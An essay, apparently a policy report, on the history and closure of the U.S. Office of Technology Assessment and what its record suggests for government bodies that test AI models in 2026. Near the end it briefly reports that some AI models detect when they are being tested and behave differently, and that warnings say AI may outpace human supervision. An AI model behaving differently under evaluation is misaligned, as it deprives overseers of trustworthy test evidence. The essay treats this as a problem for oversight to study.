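They are much less useful for a problem that has not yet arrived. For that, Congress also needs an observable event to act as a trigger and an official who must report when it happens. When OTA advised in 1986 that a law on access to electronic works could wait, it could have suggested reopening the question when, say, a quarter of public libraries' spending went on works they could not own. Nobody had to collect that figure, so the moment passed without a decision. CONTU's advice to monitor works made by computers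 was also weakened by the lack of a trigger and a duty to report.

### The case for waiting

Waiting can also be the right choice. In 1964, Abraham Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, thought it safer to write general language and let courts apply it to particular machines. An early rule has to describe a technology that is still changing. If the description is wrong, people arrange their business around the mistake, and Congress may take decades to correct it. Within seven years, the law on home taping proved not to cover computers, while the general right to reproduce a work still covers the training of language models.

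General wording does not always lead to inaction. In 1966 the House Judiciary Committee expected that electronic images might replace printed copies in some situations. It gave copyright owners their first explicit right to display a work in public, and its definition of display covered showing a copy by film, slide, television image or "any other device or process". Congress kept this approach in the 1976 Act. In 2007 a federal appeals court applied the display right to the thumbnails in Google's image search, though it found that Google's use of them was fair.

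The case for waiting is strongest when courts already have a general rule to apply, the injured people can sue (as publishers and record companies can), and money or a later ruling can repair the harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly argues that late regulation of pollution succeeds only if nature can recover from the damage and does not suddenly collapse.

Copyright meets these conditions fairly well, but privacy and security often do not. A court cannot undo the harm once a foreign government has obtained 21.5 million background-check records. Someone whose benefits stop because of a bad file match may be unable to afford a lawyer. Vague wording can also favour whoever applies it first. The Privacy Act's exception for "routine use" was as general as Kaminstein's wording, and agencies used it to justify the exchanges that the Act should have limited.

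Even in copyright, waiting left authors and AI companies uncertain for years, and the answer now depends partly on which of them can pay for an appeal.

### Seven explanations for twelve warnings

| Explanation | Warnings it fits well |
|---|---|
| The Collingridge dilemma, in its weaker form | **6:** home copying, electronic mail, altered images, works made by computers, file matching, companies' files |
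| Organised interests | **4:** copying works into computers, home copying, companies' files, monitoring of workers |
| No owner | **3:** file matching, companies' files, works made by computers |
| Options without a trigger | **2:** works made by computers, access in place of ownership |
| A certain cost against a possible loss, including predictable surprises | **1:** insecure federal computers |
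| Committees' control of OTA's subjects | **1:** companies' files |
| Kingdon's policy windows | Nearly all, but only in hindsight |

The dilemma comes first partly because it combines a claim about missing knowledge with one about entrenched habits. The case of companies' files appears in four rows of the table, so it cannot show which cause mattered most. Hidden cameras and the limits of software copyright appear in none of the first six rows. Waiting worked fairly well for software, but the failure to act on cameras remains unexplained.

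With seven explanations and only twelve cases, each explanation was likely to fit some of the cases. The cases are also not independent, because they come from one country and a small circle of people. Robert Kastenmeier alone was involved in at least four. The cases can disprove a universal claim, such as that governments never act before a harm is obvious, but they can't show how much each cause contributes.

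The twelve cases also include only accurate warnings, so they cannot show whether accuracy made a response more likely. The false alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project suggests that it may not have. That alarm prompted Britain and the Pentagon to plan hundreds of millions of dollars in spending, while the accurate warnings about computer security brought the National Bureau of Standards very little money.

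## Why was the Office of Technology Assessment closed, and what took its place?

In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years, after promising a smaller government. The next month Senate Republicans voted to recommend closing OTA. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who had helped write the recommendation, became chairman of the subcommittee that set OTA's budget. That budget was by then about $22 million, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies.

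### The votes of 1995

In the House, Ron Packard of California left OTA out of the spending bill for 1996. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had run the glass company Corning and was due to chair OTA's board, tried to restore it. He told the House that he had spent his business life cutting costs, but that "never once did we cut the research". He proposed to keep OTA at $15 million a year inside the Library of Congress and to cut about 50 of its 190 jobs.

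On 21 June the House accepted Houghton's wording by 228 votes to 201, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). A second vote, to put the amendment into the bill, would normally have been a formality. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) says that the Republican leadership instead told its members to defeat it. The presiding officer ended the vote at 213 to 214 while two OTA supporters were hurrying down the aisle. After an uproar, the leaders allowed another vote the next day. Packard warned members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, "very strongly does not support this amendment", but it passed by 220 to 204, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows. About thirty Republicans voted for it.

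The House Rules Committee allowed only amendments that did not raise the bill's total, so Houghton's amendment had to take its money from the Library of Congress. He and his Democratic ally Vic Fazio promised to restore the money later, but the Librarian evidently doubted this and began advising members to vote against the amendment.

Ernest Hollings proposed a similar rescue in the Senate. It failed on 20 July by 54 votes to 45, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Members of both houses then met to reconcile their bills. Fazio moved to fund OTA without touching the Library's budget, but his motion failed on a tie vote. Sternberg, in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*, dates the decision to 27 July. OTA closed on 29 September.

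Representative Stephen Horn and Senator Robert Bennett voted against OTA. Within three years, they were leading Congress's work on the Year 2000 problem.

### Slow reports and too few friends

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, complained six years later that OTA's reports often "came well after the decisions had been made". The criticism was fair, since a full assessment took OTA one to two years. But Packard named the National Academies, the private bodies of leading scientists, engineers and doctors that advise the government, as one alternative for Congress. Their studies took 18 months on average, after six to nine months to arrange a contract, so Congress would have had little reason to prefer them if it cared mainly about speed.

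Walker also said at the time that OTA could survive only if it produced shorter studies. Kunkle, writing before OTA's fate was decided, thought this left it with no good defence, because quick answers would duplicate the work of the Congressional Research Service and conservatives would see any claim to a more independent role as a government attempt to steer industry.

Peter Blair, OTA's former assistant director, gives more weight to its lack of supporters in Congress. He told Statecraft that OTA had mainly served the leaders of the standing committees, and that the members who arrived in 1995 "didn't know what OTA was, didn't care". He remembers a third of Congress turning over, though in the House it was closer to a fifth. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *A Vision for the Future* makes a similar point and adds that OTA's work, unlike GAO's, did not examine how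 the government spent taxpayers' money.

The House votes count against the simplest version of this explanation. Fourteen members spoke for OTA on the floor, only three of them from its board, and the Republican-controlled House voted to keep it. OTA seems to have lacked support mainly among the new congressional leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House did not formally appoint its members of OTA's board that year.

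### A whole agency for 1 per cent

OTA said it was closed because it had become a symbol of the leadership's ability to shrink the government. Its opponents' speeches largely support this explanation, though OTA had reason to prefer it to the idea that its work was poor. Packard, one of those opponents, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" and had good, solid professionals, but he argued that other agencies did the same work.

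Mack went further in the Senate, saying that Congress could get such information from people outside government and that computers had come about without OTA's help. He also pointed out that OTA had never reported on the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Hollings replied, in the Congressional Record (1995), that the committee chairmen had favoured the project and had not wanted a study. His reply cleared OTA of negligence, but it also showed how easily a chairman could keep the office from studying an awkward subject.

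OTA was a convenient target partly because closing it let Republicans say, as Blair observes, that they had eliminated a whole agency, at a cost to Congress of about 1 per cent of its budget. The cuts to GAO saved far more money but left that agency in place. Mack reports that GAO's staff was due to fall from 5,150 in 1993 to 3,865, a loss of more than six times OTA's entire workforce.

This explanation is the best supported, and it accounts for why the leadership was determined to win a vote over so small a sum. Even so, one more vote in the final committee would have saved OTA, at least for a time.

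### Missile defence and the charge of bias

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. The next year OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who found that the shield would not work as first envisaged. OTA published two more critical reports, in 1985 and 1988. The administration accused OTA of revealing secrets, a charge that Kunkle says did not hold up. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme. John Gibbons, then OTA's director, had three analysts review Carter's paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them hostile to missile defence too. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

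Blair, who was there, doubts that this was the main reason for the closure, and the 1995 debate supports his view. Curt Weldon, a Republican who wanted more missile defence, had just helped add $800 million for it to a military bill. He told the House that much of the evidence for the increase came from OTA, and he voted to save the office.

The general charge of bias dates back to at least 1980, when the journalist Donald Lambro wrote in *Fat City* that OTA studied whatever interested Senator Edward Kennedy and then agreed with him. Gingrich called the office "a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats" whose advice was often bad. He also thought that members could simply talk to scientists. Blair answers that Congress already hears from plenty of scientists and needs something like a house inspector, an independent person who checks what everyone else has said.

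Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon professor, offered a less personal explanation in 2006. Democrats had dominated Congress for nearly all of OTA's existence, so Republicans were bound to suspect an office that worked for committee chairmen, however careful its staff were. Hardly anyone raised bias in the debates over closing OTA, and several senior Republicans, including Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, defended its neutrality. Suspicion may still have made it easier for the leaders to cut OTA rather than something else.

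In 2005 Gibbons warned that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". Blair agrees that this is true today, but thinks members of the two parties could still work together in committee in the 1990s.

### What Congress lost

The day before OTA closed, Houghton said, "OTA soon will be a memory, and we will discover what is lost." In their final year, the staff finished a record 61 reports, some of them shortened. A small team then preserved all 755 of the office's publications on compact discs and put the most recent ones on the internet. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it.

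When OTA closed, Congress lost analysts who could help in ways a printed report could not. More than half of the professional staff had doctorates, and they stayed available after a report came out. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, OTA's analysts worked for both sides, using their models to show how a proposed clause would affect a particular state.

OTA also closed at a bad time for the study of computing, seven weeks after the browser company Netscape went public and set off the internet boom. GAO handled the Year 2000 problem well without OTA's help, but that problem had a known date and remedy, and OTA had also studied problems that had neither.

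### Three partial replacements

Packard had claimed that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. If so, those agencies would have continued that work after OTA closed in 1995. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, 59 in 1997 and 1998 compared with the usual 22 or so, but the number had fallen back by 2001. In 1999, the Congressional Research Service moved most of its science specialists into units on subjects such as energy and health. Its managers thought this improved their advice, but Blair thought it diluted the service's expertise in science policy.

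GAO published its first technology assessment, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, in November 2002. Congress had offered up to $500,000 for it as an experiment. By April 2020 GAO had produced 16 assessments. Between May 2004 and May 2017, as smartphones and social media spread, it gave Congress no assessment that was mainly about computing.

| Body | Size | Output | Speed |
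|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, until 1995 | About 190 staff | About 750 publications in 23 years | One to two years for a full assessment |
| GAO's technology team | 49 staff in early 2019, with plans for up to 140 | 16 assessments from 2002 to April 2020 | About a year for the first |
| Congressional Research Service | About 600 staff, covering every subject | Private answers to members, and reports | Hours to weeks, sometimes months |
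| National Academies | More than 6,000 volunteer experts a year | Usually about 22 studies for each two-year Congress | About two years, including the contract |

In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO gathered its specialists into a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team has since grown to more than 100 people. It writes two-page briefings, which address some of the old complaints about length and speed. In 2024 and 2025 it published several assessments of generative AI.

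Blair supports GAO's effort but says the features that made OTA's assessments strong, such as peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers, "are not getting realized" there. This seems too harsh on outside advice, since GAO consulted 35 external experts for its first assessment alone. His criticism of the staffing is better supported. OTA could hire specialists for one study and replace them when the subject changed, whereas GAO has something closer to a permanent civil service, and its main business is still auditing. GAO's team also has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board.

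### Attempts to bring OTA back

Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman from New Jersey, introduced a bill in 2001 to revive OTA at $20 million a year. It had 87 co-sponsors but never left committee. In 2004 he tried to give GAO $30 million for a technology centre instead, but the House rejected his amendment by 252 votes to 115, as AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reports. Later amendments asked for only $2.5 million. One by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, lost by 179 votes to 223 in 2016.

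In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, voted $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final law left the money out. That September Takano and the Republican senator Thom Tillis proposed a redesigned office that took account of the old complaints. Any member could have requested a study, and staff could have briefed members without waiting for the board's approval. Neither house acted on the proposal.

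The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed the question for Congress that year, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving OTA. A panel member explained that Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for 25 years, which raised doubts about whether support for a new office would last. That worry was reasonable but not decisive. In 1995 Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference, a small agency that advises on government procedure, but revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

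There seems to have been no serious attempt to restore OTA in 2025 or 2026. The main fight in 2025 was over its largest successor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress kept it level that November.

### The offices that survived in Europe

By 1995 at least seven European countries and the European Community had copied or adapted OTA's methods. Three of the offices that survived differ from OTA in ways that probably helped them.

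Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology began in 1989 with private donations because Parliament would not pay for it. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. The office is best known for its four-page notes, which go to members of both houses rather than mainly to committee chairmen. Germany's Bundestag has had an office since 1990, staffed by a research institute in Karlsruhe under a contract that comes up for renewal every few years. The parties normally agree on the subjects it studies, which makes it harder for any of them to call the results partisan. In the European Parliament, a panel of members has chosen topics since 1987 and paid outside researchers to study them, with support from a small secretariat in the Parliament's administration. All three offices stayed smaller than OTA, so closing one would have saved little money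 and impressed few voters.

The Danish Board of Technology was small, well regarded and famous for asking panels of ordinary citizens to judge new technologies, but in 2011 the government withdrew the grant the board relied on. It then carried on as a private foundation that had to find its own clients.

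## What does the record suggest for public bodies that study AI?

When governments began to study advanced AI in 2023, they mostly created new bodies instead of enlarging the offices that already advised their parliaments. Two of the new bodies obtain AI models and test them, which was never the job of OTA or CONTU. Three others bring in outside experts to summarise research or give advice.

### Five bodies in late 2026

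| Body | Job | Size | Access to unreleased models | Power to trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests powerful models and studies safeguards | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Yes, if companies agree | None |
| US centre, now called CAISSI | Tests models and works on standards | Tiny, with no permanent head | Yes, if companies agree | None of its own |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarises research for governments | About 100 outside experts | No | None |
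| UN scientific panel | Writes one summary report a year | 40 experts | No | None |
| EU scientific panel | Advises the European Commission's AI Office | Up to 60 experts | Only through the Commission | Can send the Commission a formal alert |

The AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's science ministry, began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff try to find out what people could misuse an AI model for, preferably before the model is released. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting good engineers for less pay than companies offer. Its funding looks safe for now, as the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

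The institute's access to models is less secure, because no law obliges a company to share one. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers because it wanted to secure American systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, noted that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The White House dropped its request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The institute had gone without access for 17 days because of a decision in another country.

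The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Collins's *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026) reports that its head left in July 2026 after three months, with no public explanation. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that staff were reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department.

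The International AI Safety Report originated at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the experts who write it, and about thirty governments nominate advisers. The experts published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, which summarise the evidence but do not recommend policies.

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February, over American objections. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their yearly report must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it.

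Only the EU panel has a formal way to prompt regulatory action. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, its members can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Act then allows, but does not require, the Commission to demand documents, test the model, and appoint panel members to do the testing. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine the developers of such models.

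### Less power than OTA, and more need of it

CONTU and OTA had subpoena powers, but they could learn most of what they needed from published work, surveys and visits. For example, the tape recorders and office computers that OTA studied were on sale. Companies can use their strongest AI models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. The British institute therefore needs the power to demand access more than OTA did, but it does not have that power.

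The two testing bodies also work for ministers and the White House instead of a legislature. In that respect they resemble the centre that NSA opened in the early 1980s to evaluate the security of commercial computers. Manufacturers submitted products voluntarily, and evaluations often took so long that products were nearly obsolete by the time they were rated.

The AI bodies have even less time. The British institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own machines. On cyber tasks, two recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a closed model first becomes good enough at hacking to worry a government in January, anyone may be able to run something similar by the summer, and nobody can recall a model that thousands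 of people have downloaded. A report begun that January would not be finished for two years if it took 24 months, the average for an OTA report.

### What the new bodies have got right

A few points in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report can now be checked. Its experts warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier or faster for people of varying skill. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for much of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A year later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that November than in the previous six months combined. The experts were right about the problem and the mechanism, but they gave no date.

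They were much less useful on the speed of progress. They reported that experts variously thought AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. This was probably an honest account of the disagreement, but no outcome could have contradicted it. They also projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with about 100 times the computing power used for the largest models of 2023. That projection is precise enough to check, but leading companies now rarely publish the figures.

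After the experts had finished writing, OpenAI announced strong results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. By October 2025, his team had started issuing short updates because a yearly report was too slow. Under the five tests, the first edition would score well on problems and mechanisms, badly on timing, and zero on offering a government something to do, which its mandate ruled out.

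The British institute has published more measurements than predictions, and its most important warning is too recent to judge. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a letter, which his office published the next day. He told a parliamentary committee its conclusion, reading out that unless something changes, AI's abilities may grow faster than people's means to supervise and restrain it. The staff called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models, and found no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The warning identifies a problem and a mechanism, but the conclusion Burnham read out has no date. Britain's National Cyber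 Security Centre has been more specific, advising the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, a warning that can be checked in late 2028.

### Most forecasters were too slow

The record outside government is fuller. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months, including his own. The table is drawn from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

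| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
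| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take years; hundreds of other important open problems by October |
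| Large effects on jobs and economic output | Not yet (most forecasters) | None so far |

Six of the seven forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but the errors are not independent because much the same improvement in models lies behind all of them. Todd also chose and scored his own forecasts. Still, he was more bullish than most forecasters on FrontierMath and missed by a wide margin. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

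He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a low score can climb quickly once it starts to rise. Withington's 1983 forecasts similarly underestimated how quickly memory and storage would improve.

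Some people erred the other way and expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described an unusually fast rise of AI and included many checkable numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

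Jobs and output, the one slow-moving item in Todd's table, depend on employers reorganising their work, and OTA explained in 1985 why that takes years. For public bodies, this suggests that harms needing only a capable model and one determined user, such as a cyberattack, will probably come earlier than most experts expect, while harms that need wide adoption may come later. This is an inference from forecasts of capability and use, because Todd scored hardly any forecasts of harm.

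### Thresholds agreed in advance

A threshold is a measurable event that everyone agrees beforehand will force a decision. The strongest historical case for setting one is OTA's advice in 1986 that a law on access to electronic works could wait, because nobody had settled what would end the wait.

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training a general-purpose model. A developer that exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Unless the developer can show that the model is not a "systemic risk", the developer must also test it and report serious incidents.

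The 1992 home taping law's definition of a recorder was out of date within seven years. Counting training operations has the same weakness, because it is based on how developers built the best models of 2023. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, and they now also use a great deal of computing power after training, while a model works on a problem. A dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold while many harmless ones exceed it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, whereas only Congress could change the 1992 definitions.

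A better threshold would be based on what a model can do in a test, such as breaking into a typical company's network without help. Who runs the test would then matter a good deal. Companies have set thresholds of this kind for themselves since 2023, but they can also change them.

The other objection is that thresholds could cause false alarms. Suppose Britain had agreed in 1980 to respond whenever a rival country announced a large computing programme. Japan's Fifth Generation project would have met that condition, but it never produced the feared machine. Thresholds should therefore rest on measured abilities or actual incidents, and the first response should take little effort in case the alarm is false. For example, a minister could be required to publish a decision within thirty days, even if the decision is to do nothing. The United States may be developing something close to an incident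 threshold. Trump's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

### An owner for each warning

The Year 2000 repairs support assigning each warning to a named official, since agency heads knew they would be blamed for a failure. But whoever is responsible may lack money, as the National Bureau of Standards did after 1987, or have a conflicting interest, as the President's budget office did when it oversaw the Privacy Act.

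CAISI's difficulty is that the Commerce Department and the White House share control of it. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him in about April 2026. By October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, and one official spoke of coordination problems. The White House may also have a conflict of interest, because it promotes American AI abroad and so has a reason to dislike bad test results.

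Closeness to the President is not in itself a fault, since it gave John Koskinen authority over the agencies when he ran the Year 2000 effort for Clinton. The end of publication is more worrying. Willis Ware's report on computer security did little for civilian agencies during the nine years it stayed classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes similar secrecy about the government's voluntary testing rules, which officials finalised in August 2026 and had still not published on 10 September. There are good reasons to withhold instructions for an attack, but it is harder to see why the rules for deciding what to test should be secret.

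In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute might protect the centre, but OTA's statute is still in force and has not kept that office open.

In Britain, Prime Minister Burnham has more or less taken responsibility for responding to the institute's warning. He wants the G-20 countries to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and concedes that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November. No one in Britain has more authority, but he is the sixth prime minister in about ten years. A permanent official with a duty to report progress would be more likely to still be in office when the warning can be checked.

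### Scoring past reports in public

The best precedent is the National Bureau of Standards' early review of Withington's forecast, which came soon enough for a buyer to benefit from the corrections. OTA's 1993 staff review judged the policy analysis in its reports, not whether the predictions had come true. Lifland and Kokotajlo show that a small group can grade a detailed forecast within a year, and they welcomed the chance because the results help them make their next forecast.

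A public body has more to lose from having its predictions scored. OTA's opponents in Congress would have used an official list of its mistakes against it, and fear of such a list could push writers towards statements like "slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly", which can never be wrong. Scoring would also favour whatever is easiest to count, mostly test results. Someone outside the body could avoid these problems by listing the predictions on the day a report appears, and by recording vague statements and later surprises as well as hits and errors. This would suit the International AI Safety Report, because its experts publish regularly and most of them work elsewhere.

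### Monitoring and measurement

CONTU asked officials to keep watching computer authorship, but little came of the request. The review of exemptions under the 1998 copyright act, which has a timetable and a named official, has lasted. The UN panel's yearly report also has a timetable, though AI can change a lot in a year. A standing duty can also become mere paperwork, which is roughly what GAO found under the 1988 matching law.

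Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI continuously, starting with small pilot projects. They defined monitoring as repeating a measurement to detect changes, and measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Their model was NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

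OTA's count of file matches and its survey of home taping support similar data collection by public bodies that study AI, because both gave Congress independent figures that had been missing or scarce. But such data has limits, since the taping survey measured how people shared music in 1988 and could not have revealed Napster.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored their proposal, companies would exploit the lack of measurement, officials would be surprised and legislate in a hurry, and private interests would pay for measurements that suited them. Governments have adopted part of the proposal since 2023, so these predictions can't be judged clearly. One of their assumptions is already outdated. They wrote in a footnote that governments would test only what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies. Anthropic and OpenAI found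 the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 in tests of unreleased models. A government that tested only products on sale would have had to wait for the companies to tell it about them.

Privileged access again creates a danger of capture, because a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. Clark worked at Anthropic when he helped write the proposal. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help build an industry of private firms that evaluate AI, with official certification. That would add capacity quickly, but a firm that depends on developers' fees has much the same problem. A legal right of access, with public money for the tests, would reduce the danger. Britain would still struggle to enforce that right against a company whose models and staff are mostly in California.

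The tools for studying AI are also unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists reliable evaluation, outside access to models and the prediction of future developments among the unsolved problems. It adds that some aims conflict, since wide access to a model can make it harder to keep secure.

### Where the comparison with earlier computing fails

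In most of the older cases, a legislature that took a warning seriously had years to act, as Congress had before Napster. New AI results have already overtaken a report between its writing and its publication, so a response that needs a new statute each time will usually be late. This makes the case for thresholds and standing powers stronger than it would be from the older cases alone.

People could learn what a tape recorder or a file-matching program would do by reading its design. Developers learn much of what an AI model does only by testing it, and some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for an ordinary machine, and none of the historical cases shows how to correct for this.

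The British institute worries most about AI improving itself without human involvement, which it thinks has "come a lot closer in recent months". This has no real precedent either. Withington could extend a trend in memory chips because people would keep designing them at roughly human speed. If models do more of the research on their successors, past trends may be a poor guide, and forecasters who have just learned to expect faster progress could still underestimate it.

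Public bodies that study AI have an easier job in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most powerful models and a government can quickly contact them all. In the 1980s, it took a survey just to find out how often the government matched its files. The institute's figures on open-weight models suggest that the advantage of having only a few companies to contact lasts about half a year for any given level of hacking ability.
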